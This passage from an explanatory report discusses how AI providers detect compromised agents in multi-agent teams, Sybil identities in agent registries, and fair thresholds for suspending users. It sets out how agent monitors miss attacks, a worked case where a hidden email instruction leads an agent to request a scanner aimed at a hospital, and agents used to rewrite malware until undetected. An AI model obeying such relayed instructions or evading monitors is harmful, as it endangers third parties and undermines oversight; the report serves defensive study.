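An infection can also be hard to see in any one agent. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked one member of a six-agent team and compared the result with a normal run. No agent's state, as represented by a list of numbers, changed by more than 3 per cent, but the whole team's state changed by 52 per cent. This suggests that a monitor checking agents one at a time could miss an attack, although the figures don't measure damage.

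### Finding compromised agents from their messages

Researchers usually test detectors on small teams of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They turn some members into attackers and check whether the detector identifies them.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats agents as points in a network and their messages as the links. After each round, a graph neural network estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker. The system then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so they can still receive messages but can't send any. The researchers tested it against malicious instructions, attacks through tools and false records planted in agents' memories.

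In a team of 65 agents, 51 per cent were behaving wrongly after three rounds without the defence, compared with 12 per cent with it. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, attacks through tools did more damage with the defence than without it in all four network layouts. In a chain, for example, 29 per cent of agents behaved wrongly with the defence and 21 per cent without it. Perhaps the defence had silenced agents that were correcting the others.

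G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks, so it works less well when attackers try something new. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained it on malicious instructions and tested it on planted memories. It ranked a random attacker as riskier than a random healthy agent only 60 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent in their main tests. Their own method, which learns only from normal conversations and looks for agents that stand out, did so 73 to 79 per cent of the time.

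In these tests exactly three agents were compromised, and the detector always flagged three, so it cut off a healthy agent for every attacker it missed. If it caught two of the three attackers in a team of eight, it would cut off one of the five healthy agents. With no attackers present, it would cut off three of eight healthy agents.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports how often this kind of mistake happens as the number of attackers varies. It compares both methods with a new one, AcMAS, which ignores the network and examines each agent's activations, the numbers its model computes as it works. The ranges cover five kinds of test.

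| Detector | Compromised agents caught | Healthy agents flagged | Caught, agents working at their own pace | Healthy flagged, agents working at their own pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

When agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, G-Safeguard was barely more likely to flag a compromised agent than a healthy one, and BlindGuard was more likely to flag a healthy agent than a compromised one. Results for both also varied widely between runs. The comparison comes from the developers of AcMAS, who had an interest in AcMAS doing well. It doesn't separate healthy neighbours of compromised agents from other healthy agents, so it can't show how many false alarms came from having a compromised neighbour.

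It does show that evidence about the agent itself can be far better than evidence about its connections. A provider can examine activations in its own models but usually not in another company's, so it may still need the messages to judge an outside agent.

Detectors also do worse when nobody has planted an attacker. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety*, tested them on tasks in which teams had gone wrong on their own. G-Safeguard ranked unsafe cases above safe ones only 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance, and 70 per cent after retraining on similar tasks. BlindGuard scored 46 per cent. Yu and colleagues explain that the members of an unsafe team tend to go wrong together, so none stands out. The agents all ran on the same model, which may be part of the reason.

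Yu and colleagues' own detector scored 73 per cent. It decides whether to block an agent using the higher of the agent's own risk score and the highest score among the agents that send messages to that agent. It can therefore block an agent whose own messages look harmless. Including the senders' scores catches more unsafe behaviour at any threshold but also causes more false alarms, so Yu and colleagues set the threshold to keep false alarms within a fixed limit.

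### Isolating agents or correcting messages

Isolating an agent can do harm even when the system has correctly detected that the agent is compromised. *When Agents Go Rogue* tested this on a team of five specialist agents that found documents, chose evidence and wrote an answer. With the same detector, the team finished 98 per cent of its tasks when the system corrected compromised agents, but 68 per cent when it isolated them. Isolation also let 15 per cent of attacks succeed, compared with 5 per cent under correction.

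Shi and colleagues' system acts on messages instead. Before an agent receives a message, the system simulates the message's effect on the team and removes the message if the result looks abnormal. If someone altered the message on its way from a healthy agent, the system has that agent rewrite it. In tests with false records planted in memory, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded and the team's accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 40 per cent and 78 per cent under G-Safeguard.

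Zhou and colleagues combine the two approaches by replacing attackers but only correcting what infected agents write. The detector must therefore tell attackers from infected agents, which is harder than telling both from healthy agents.

### Cheap identities and changing principals

Other ties are weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, because an agent's owner can register a thousand agents in an afternoon. Creating false identities to gain influence or escape punishment is called a Sybil attack.

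*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public register of agents that runs on three blockchains and is based on a proposed standard called ERC-8004. Most of the registered identities had no working agent behind them. Anyone could fake a reputation with a single piece of feedback, which cost between a quarter of a cent and about six cents to submit.

An agent can also change while its identity stays the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that older reputation systems don't deal with an owner who replaces an agent's code. A different program may then have earned the agent's good record. A bad record can also be out of date, since a developer can fix the fault that got an agent banned.

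One agent may also work for thousands of principals. If a travel agent's software searches for flights for a criminal and then for a retired couple, the criminal's search is not evidence about the couple.

### Identifiers and reputations

One proposal is to give agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to individual instances, such as a single chat session. A provider could then stop the session that caused harm without suspending every agent on the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar case, but warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

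Giving agents identifiers doesn't stop Sybil attacks if anyone can obtain a thousand identifiers, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal. In its example, an agent registers many false identities that praise one another. Once other agents can see that all the praise comes from one principal, they can ignore it. This works only if principals are hard to fake, but the proxy services described earlier already open accounts under false names in bulk. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

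Another approach relies more on payments than on praise. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. It rates a seller by tracing payments to it from the network that a particular buyer already trusts. The strictest version treats each payment as a pipe that can carry up to the amount paid, and bases the rating on how much could flow from the buyer to the seller. If the trusted network has paid a fraudster's whole group only $2, no member of the group can receive a flow of more than $2, however many false identities pay one another.

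In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of everything the buyers had spent. That was about 23 times as hard as fooling a standard method based on similar buyers. But the average payment was only about nine cents, so an attacker might still find it worthwhile to win a large contract.

This defence disadvantages newcomers. An honest new agent that nobody in the network has paid has no flow, and looks just like an unused false identity. Removing feedback from suspect reviewers causes the same problem. According to *AgentValve* (2026), it left between 16 and 87 per cent of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain. A buyer may reasonably prefer a seller with a record, but a provider shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence of misuse. The provider could let a new agent start with its principal's record, or give it small jobs first.

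### A relayed request

Suppose the network manager's agent asks a supplier's agent which of its machines are in the office. The supplier's agent has read an email with a hidden instruction, so its reply includes an extra line telling the reader to scan a hospital's addresses. The manager's agent obeys and asks the provider's model for a scanner aimed at the hospital, and the monitor catches the request.

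The provider can quarantine the message straight away by refusing the request, removing the extra line and, if possible, asking for a clean reply. It doesn't need to know who wrote the instruction, and the manager loses almost nothing.

The manager's agent may need quarantining too, because the instruction could still be in its memory. The provider or developer can pause that copy, remove the instruction and restart the task from a point before the message arrived. Copies that never received the message can keep working, but they share the same weakness, so the developer should test whether they would obey it.

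None of this justifies quarantining the manager. She asked for a list of machines in her own office, so the provider shouldn't count the hospital request as a violation on her account or raise her risk score. It should tell her what happened, because her agent may already have acted on the instruction elsewhere. The supplier may also be a victim.

However, the provider can't accept every claim of hijacking, because a dishonest manager could plant the instruction through a second agent and then blame that agent. A record of where each instruction came from and an identifier showing that both agents were hers would help. Labels can also prevent some infections. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a method that significantly reduces the spread of infections by marking text written by other agents, so that an agent doesn't mistake it for its user's instructions.

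### Can a provider be unfair to an agent?

On one view, a provider can't wrong an agent, because an agent has no interests of its own. If a detector wrongly cuts off a healthy agent, the manager loses her work and the developer may lose a customer, and only they have grounds to complain. The provider still has to take care, but it could isolate a hundred agents on a weak suspicion if their principals lost nothing.

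On another view, some agents may have interests, or may come to have them, so falsely accusing or deleting one could matter in itself. People who are unsure may think the possibility is worth some caution, especially when correcting an agent takes little more effort than deleting it.

Anyone who holds the second view must decide whether the agent is the model or a single copy with its own memory. If it is the model, judging one copy by another's behaviour is close to judging a person by their own past conduct, and hardly counts as guilt by association. If it is the single copy, that copy could object to a ban based on a message that only another copy had read.

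The two views can also lead to different responses. Erasing the agent's memory and restarting it may suit the manager, who wants her list by the end of the day. But if the agent is the copy with that memory, a long pause would be better for it than erasure.

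## Matching the response to the strength of the link

Pausing an agent usually does less harm than erasing it, so a provider can reasonably pause one on weaker evidence. The same goes for people. A friendship with a banned user may justify a closer look at someone's request for a network scanner, but it is not nearly enough to justify banning her.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let *p* be the probability that a requester is misusing the service, *C* the cost of acting against her if she is innocent, and *H* the harm that acting prevents if she is guilty. On average, acting prevents *p* × *H* of harm and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The provider should act only if the first amount is larger, which is the same as

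*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

This is a standard result for classifiers when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives it the same way.

Suppose a closer look at her request does 1 unit of harm if she is innocent, through lost privacy and delay, and prevents 49 units of harm if she is guilty. The provider should then look closer if the probability of misuse is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. If a suspension does 100 units of harm if she is innocent and prevents 100 units if she is guilty, the provider should suspend her only if that probability is above 50 per cent.

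The table applies these invented figures to the probabilities in the earlier worked example. The last two columns give the harm prevented minus the burden on innocent people, per 100 requesters of each kind.

| What the monitor knows | Probability of misuse | Closer look | Suspension |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tie that 1% of innocent people have | 3.8% | +90 | −9,240 |
| The same tie plus an overlapping content flag | 17% | +750 | −6,600 |
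| A tie that 0.1% of innocent people have | 29% | +1,350 | −4,200 |
| The 1% tie plus an independent content flag | 67% | +3,250 | +3,400 |

A closer look does more good than harm in every row, but suspension does so only in the last. The 17 per cent row is the dangerous one, because a monitor that mistook the overlapping flag for an independent one would report 67 per cent and suspend people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold can't guarantee any error rate when a model is overconfident. It also criticises older methods for forcing a decision in every case instead of letting the system abstain when it is unsure. For a provider, abstaining would mean passing the case to a person.

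Even at 67 per cent, suspension is only slightly better than a closer look. The 50 per cent threshold compares suspension with doing nothing, but the provider has other options. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. With the costs above, suspension beats a closer look only when the probability is above 66 per cent. Better reviewers would raise that threshold, to 91 per cent if their closer look prevented 90 units of harm instead of 49.

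Doctors reason about tests and treatment in the same way. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model from 1980 with two thresholds. Below the lower one, the disease is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above the higher one, the doctor can start treatment without a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds depend partly on how accurate the test is.

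A catastrophic risk is a reason to impose a narrow restriction early, but it is a reason to suspend early only if people can get around the narrow restriction. Suppose a requester might be making a biological weapon, *H* is 10,000, and suspension would do an innocent person 100 units of harm. If suspension were the only option, the formula would require a probability of only 1 per cent, and the provider could suspend everyone with a banned friend. But the provider could instead block only requests about dangerous biology. Suppose this prevents 9,900 units of harm and does an innocent person 2 units of harm. Adding a suspension would prevent only another 100 units and do an innocent person another 98, so it would again need a probability of about 50 per cent.

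However high the probability, a ban also needs evidence about the requester herself, for the reasons given earlier.

### Who pays for a mistake?

A provider that bans an innocent customer loses a subscription, but the customer may lose her work and spend a week trying to recover it. If the provider counts only its own loss, *C* might be 1 instead of 100, and the threshold for suspension would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. In the earlier example, the provider would then suspend all 1,039 people with the common tie, of whom 999 are innocent, and the policy would look carefully reasoned because it followed the formula.

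This objection is right about *C*, but the provider doesn't bear most of *H* either. If someone breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A provider that bore 1 per cent of both *C* and *H* would set the same threshold as one that bore all of both, so the threshold changes only if the provider bears a larger share of one than of the other.

Providers probably face more pressure to avoid missing a dangerous user than to avoid banning an innocent one. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI faced lawsuits for not reporting a user to the police. After suspending Belo, apparently wrongly, Anthropic faced a few days of complaints. Two cases don't prove a pattern, and a provider that kept locking out large customers would soon notice the lost revenue. But this suggests only that providers will be careful with large customers, while being too quick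 to ban individuals and small firms.

A provider can correct for this by estimating *C* from the requester's side and by paying compensation for wrongful suspensions. It can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can still log in to export their data, though the company may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A wrongly banned novelist loses much less if she can download her drafts.

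### From ignoring a tie to calling the police

Most ties should have no effect. If 1 requester in 1,000 misuses the service and the provider has banned one student on a campus network, the other students are still likely to be well below the 2 per cent threshold.

When a tie matters, the mildest response is to check the request more closely. A second automated check can read her request for a scanner, and a human reviewer needs to see it only if that check finds something. Otherwise, at a 3.8 per cent probability of misuse, reviewers would read the conversations of about 25 innocent people for every misuser. Reading the one request is also less intrusive than reading everything she has written.

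The provider can also ask the requester for information that depends on the tie. If she shares a payment card with a banned user, a passport can help show that she is a different person. If she is only his friend, the provider should ask what the scanner is for and whose network she wants to scan. OpenAI asks both kinds of question before it gives security researchers special access. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, applicants verify their identity, and their requests must concern systems they own or have permission to test.

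#### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the company planned to do this in a "small number of cases", and that the process compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine check. Businesses also have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

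The user needs a physical government ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and a phone with a camera. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identities and to meet its legal and safety obligations, not to train its models.

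An identity check takes a few minutes for someone with a valid passport. It is much harder for someone whose only current document is a temporary one, and a dissident may have good reasons not to give any company a copy of her passport. People who fail because of a blurred photo can try again and then ask Anthropic for help. But passing may not be enough to keep an account, since some Russian passport holders lost theirs after uploading their documents.

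A post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, describes a similar problem. Its writer, a security researcher, had passed Persona's identity check but kept getting a message that the account was ineligible or that OpenAI couldn't verify it. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person instantly. One post can't show how often this happens, but it does show that asking for identification is a mild response only if the provider accepts valid identification.

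#### Limits, suspensions and referrals

The next step is to limit dangerous capabilities. The requester could still use the model to translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet, but not to write attack code. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and acknowledges that it will sometimes flag legitimate security work. Such a limit should end when the review ends.

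A researcher who runs into such limits can apply for vetted access. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes programmes that give verified defenders more capable and permissive models, but individual members need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Requiring the key is reasonable because it makes it harder for an intruder to use a trusted researcher's account.

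Suspension stops everything the requester does with the service. A suspension of a few hours does much less harm than a permanent ban, so a provider can impose one on weaker evidence, as in the emergencies described earlier. The provider should say when the suspension will end.

Whether a provider should call the police depends on the danger to other people, not on how many rules the user has broken. A provider may ban a million spammers without reporting any of them, but it might need to report one frightening message from an account in good standing. If it makes a mistake, officers may search an innocent person's home, and a successful appeal to the provider won't undo that.

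In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. When a provider reports someone partly because of a tie, it should tell the police what the person wrote, what the tie is and how the provider knows about it. It should not just send a risk score, because the police may read far more into the score than the provider meant.

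### Helping people and punishing them

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the provider plans to respond. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used ties to look for people who might need help. They studied 500 Reddit users who later posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum. Of the first group's writing, the model was given only what came before their first post in that forum.

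Adding posts by a person's close ties helped the model only when the researchers chose those ties carefully. The model reached an F1 score of 0.84 using the person's own posts. Adding posts by the ten most prominent people in that person's circle of contacts raised the score to 0.90, while adding posts by unconnected users lowered it to 0.68. Pooling everything, including the person's comments and all the replies to them, lowered it to 0.64.

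The task was easier than it would be in practice, partly because half of the people in the study were at risk. If only 1 in 100 were, a model with the same error rates would be right about roughly 8 per cent of the people it flagged. That is high enough to justify showing them a helpline number, which does almost no harm to those who don't need it, but far too low to justify closing their accounts or sending the police.

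Shimgekar and colleagues warn against punitive uses of their work. They also point out that people who know a platform is drawing such conclusions may change what they write or stop writing. Someone who expects to lose her account for sounding desperate has good reason to stop writing.

#### Chicago's list

The Chicago police tried to use one list, the Strategic Subject List, for both purposes. It began in 2013 and was supposed to identify people at high risk of gun violence so that the police could step in early. At first, the police estimated each person's risk of being murdered only from their ties to other people. They counted how many people arrested alongside that person had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were one step further away in the network of arrests.

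*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, evaluated this version by comparing the 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. After a year, those on the list were no less likely to have been shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to have been arrested for a shooting, although this involved only nine people, and they weren't significantly more likely to have been arrested overall.

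District commanders had almost no guidance on how to help anyone, so most of them told officers to contact the people on the list. According to the police, officers also looked through it for suspects after a shooting, even though it was a list of likely victims. Saunders and colleagues accept that this may have helped to solve some shootings, but it didn't protect the people on the list.

Three of the 426 (0.7 per cent) were murdered that year, more than 200 times the risk for an average resident. That risk would easily justify offering someone a job or a counsellor, but it is very weak evidence about whether that person has shot anybody. Saunders and colleagues similarly argue that false positives matter little when the response is benign and cheap, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive.

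Later versions stopped using ties between people arrested together, but had other faults. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, almost 400,000 people by July 2018. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, even though the programme was meant to protect victims. The police could use the scores both to refer people to social services and to identify repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. One commander thought that about 95 per cent of people with scores were gang members or their associates, but police records identified only 16 per cent as gang members.

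The police also left the scores unchanged for nearly two and a half years. They shared the scores with the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. Staff at these agencies said nobody had told them how to use the scores. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

An AI provider could easily end up using an estimate made to help a user against her. Suppose it notices that several of her contacts have written about suicide, and shows her a helpline number. If it also stores this as "elevated risk" in the record its fraud team uses, someone may later restrict her account because of what her friends wrote. The provider should record why it made each estimate, and staff who decide on bans should not have access to estimates made to help people.

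### What a provider could publish

Outsiders can't check any of this unless providers publish results. A provider could start by reporting results separately for each type of tie. For shared cards, for example, it could report how many more misusers it catches by using them and how many more innocent people it flags. A single figure for all ties would hide the useless ones, just as pooling everything in the Reddit study hid the useful posts.

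A provider should also count its mistakes both by decision and by person, because one decision can ban a whole cluster of people. Suppose it correctly bans 940 people one at a time, then wrongly bans a company with 60 users. About 0.1 per cent of its 941 decisions were wrong, but 6 per cent of the 1,000 people it banned were innocent. Publishing only the first figure would make the provider look much more careful than its customers found it to be.

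Ties need expiry dates, which Chicago's scores in effect lacked. An internet address may pass to another household within days, and a tie through an employer usually stops mattering when someone changes jobs. The provider could publish how long it relies on each type of tie before rechecking it.

An audit would show whether the monitor's use of ties leads to harsher treatment of one group, such as an ethnic group. The provider could ask volunteers to tell an outside auditor which groups they belong to, so that the monitor never has that information. The auditor could then compare how often the provider restricts innocent people in each group, although the volunteers may not be typical of other users.

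#### Bans and appeals

Anthropic already publishes some of its enforcement figures. The table combines Anthropic's reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
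| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

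The figures are consistent with very different error rates. If half of the people Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed, and reviewers recognised every mistake, the 42,000 reversals would imply 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7 per cent of all bans. If only 5 per cent appealed and reviewers recognised half of those mistakes, there would have been 1.68 million wrongful bans, or 15 per cent. People banned because of their connections may be especially unlikely to appeal, since they often can't tell what they are supposed to have done.

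A provider could estimate how often its bans are wrong by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If it also recorded which bans depended on the requester's ties to others, it could publish a separate error rate for them.

Someone independent should decide appeals. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team designs the detection systems and also decides the appeals, so it is judging its own work. It received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, far too many for an outside panel to hear. A panel could still hear appeals of permanent bans based mainly on a network link, along with a random sample of the rest, if it could see the evidence and overturn decisions.

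If Anthropic suspends an organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing now sees a notice naming the organisation and can ask for a review. She can at least tell from the notice that the problem may have nothing to do with her.

### Do explanations help offenders?

Offenders work around signals they know about. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents rewrote the malware and repeated this until no product detected it. A group like that would benefit from a message explaining which card or device had exposed it.

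A provider can tell someone what it has concluded without revealing the clue that led it there. If it writes, "We think this account belongs to someone we banned," a returning offender learns almost nothing, because he knows who he is and has just discovered that the provider caught him. But an innocent person learns that she needs to prove her identity. If the provider says only that she broke the rules, she has nothing to answer, whatever the law requires the provider to explain.

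The provider's explanations do help a criminal with hundreds of accounts, who could change one detail at a time to see which accounts the provider links together. But he could learn much the same from the bans alone, and the provider can delay its explanations when it has strong evidence that someone opened accounts in bulk.

A restriction based on friendship is harder to explain, because any real explanation would reveal the friend's ban. If the provider isn't willing to reveal the ban, it shouldn't restrict the requester over the friendship. It can still ask her what she wants the scanner for without mentioning her friend.
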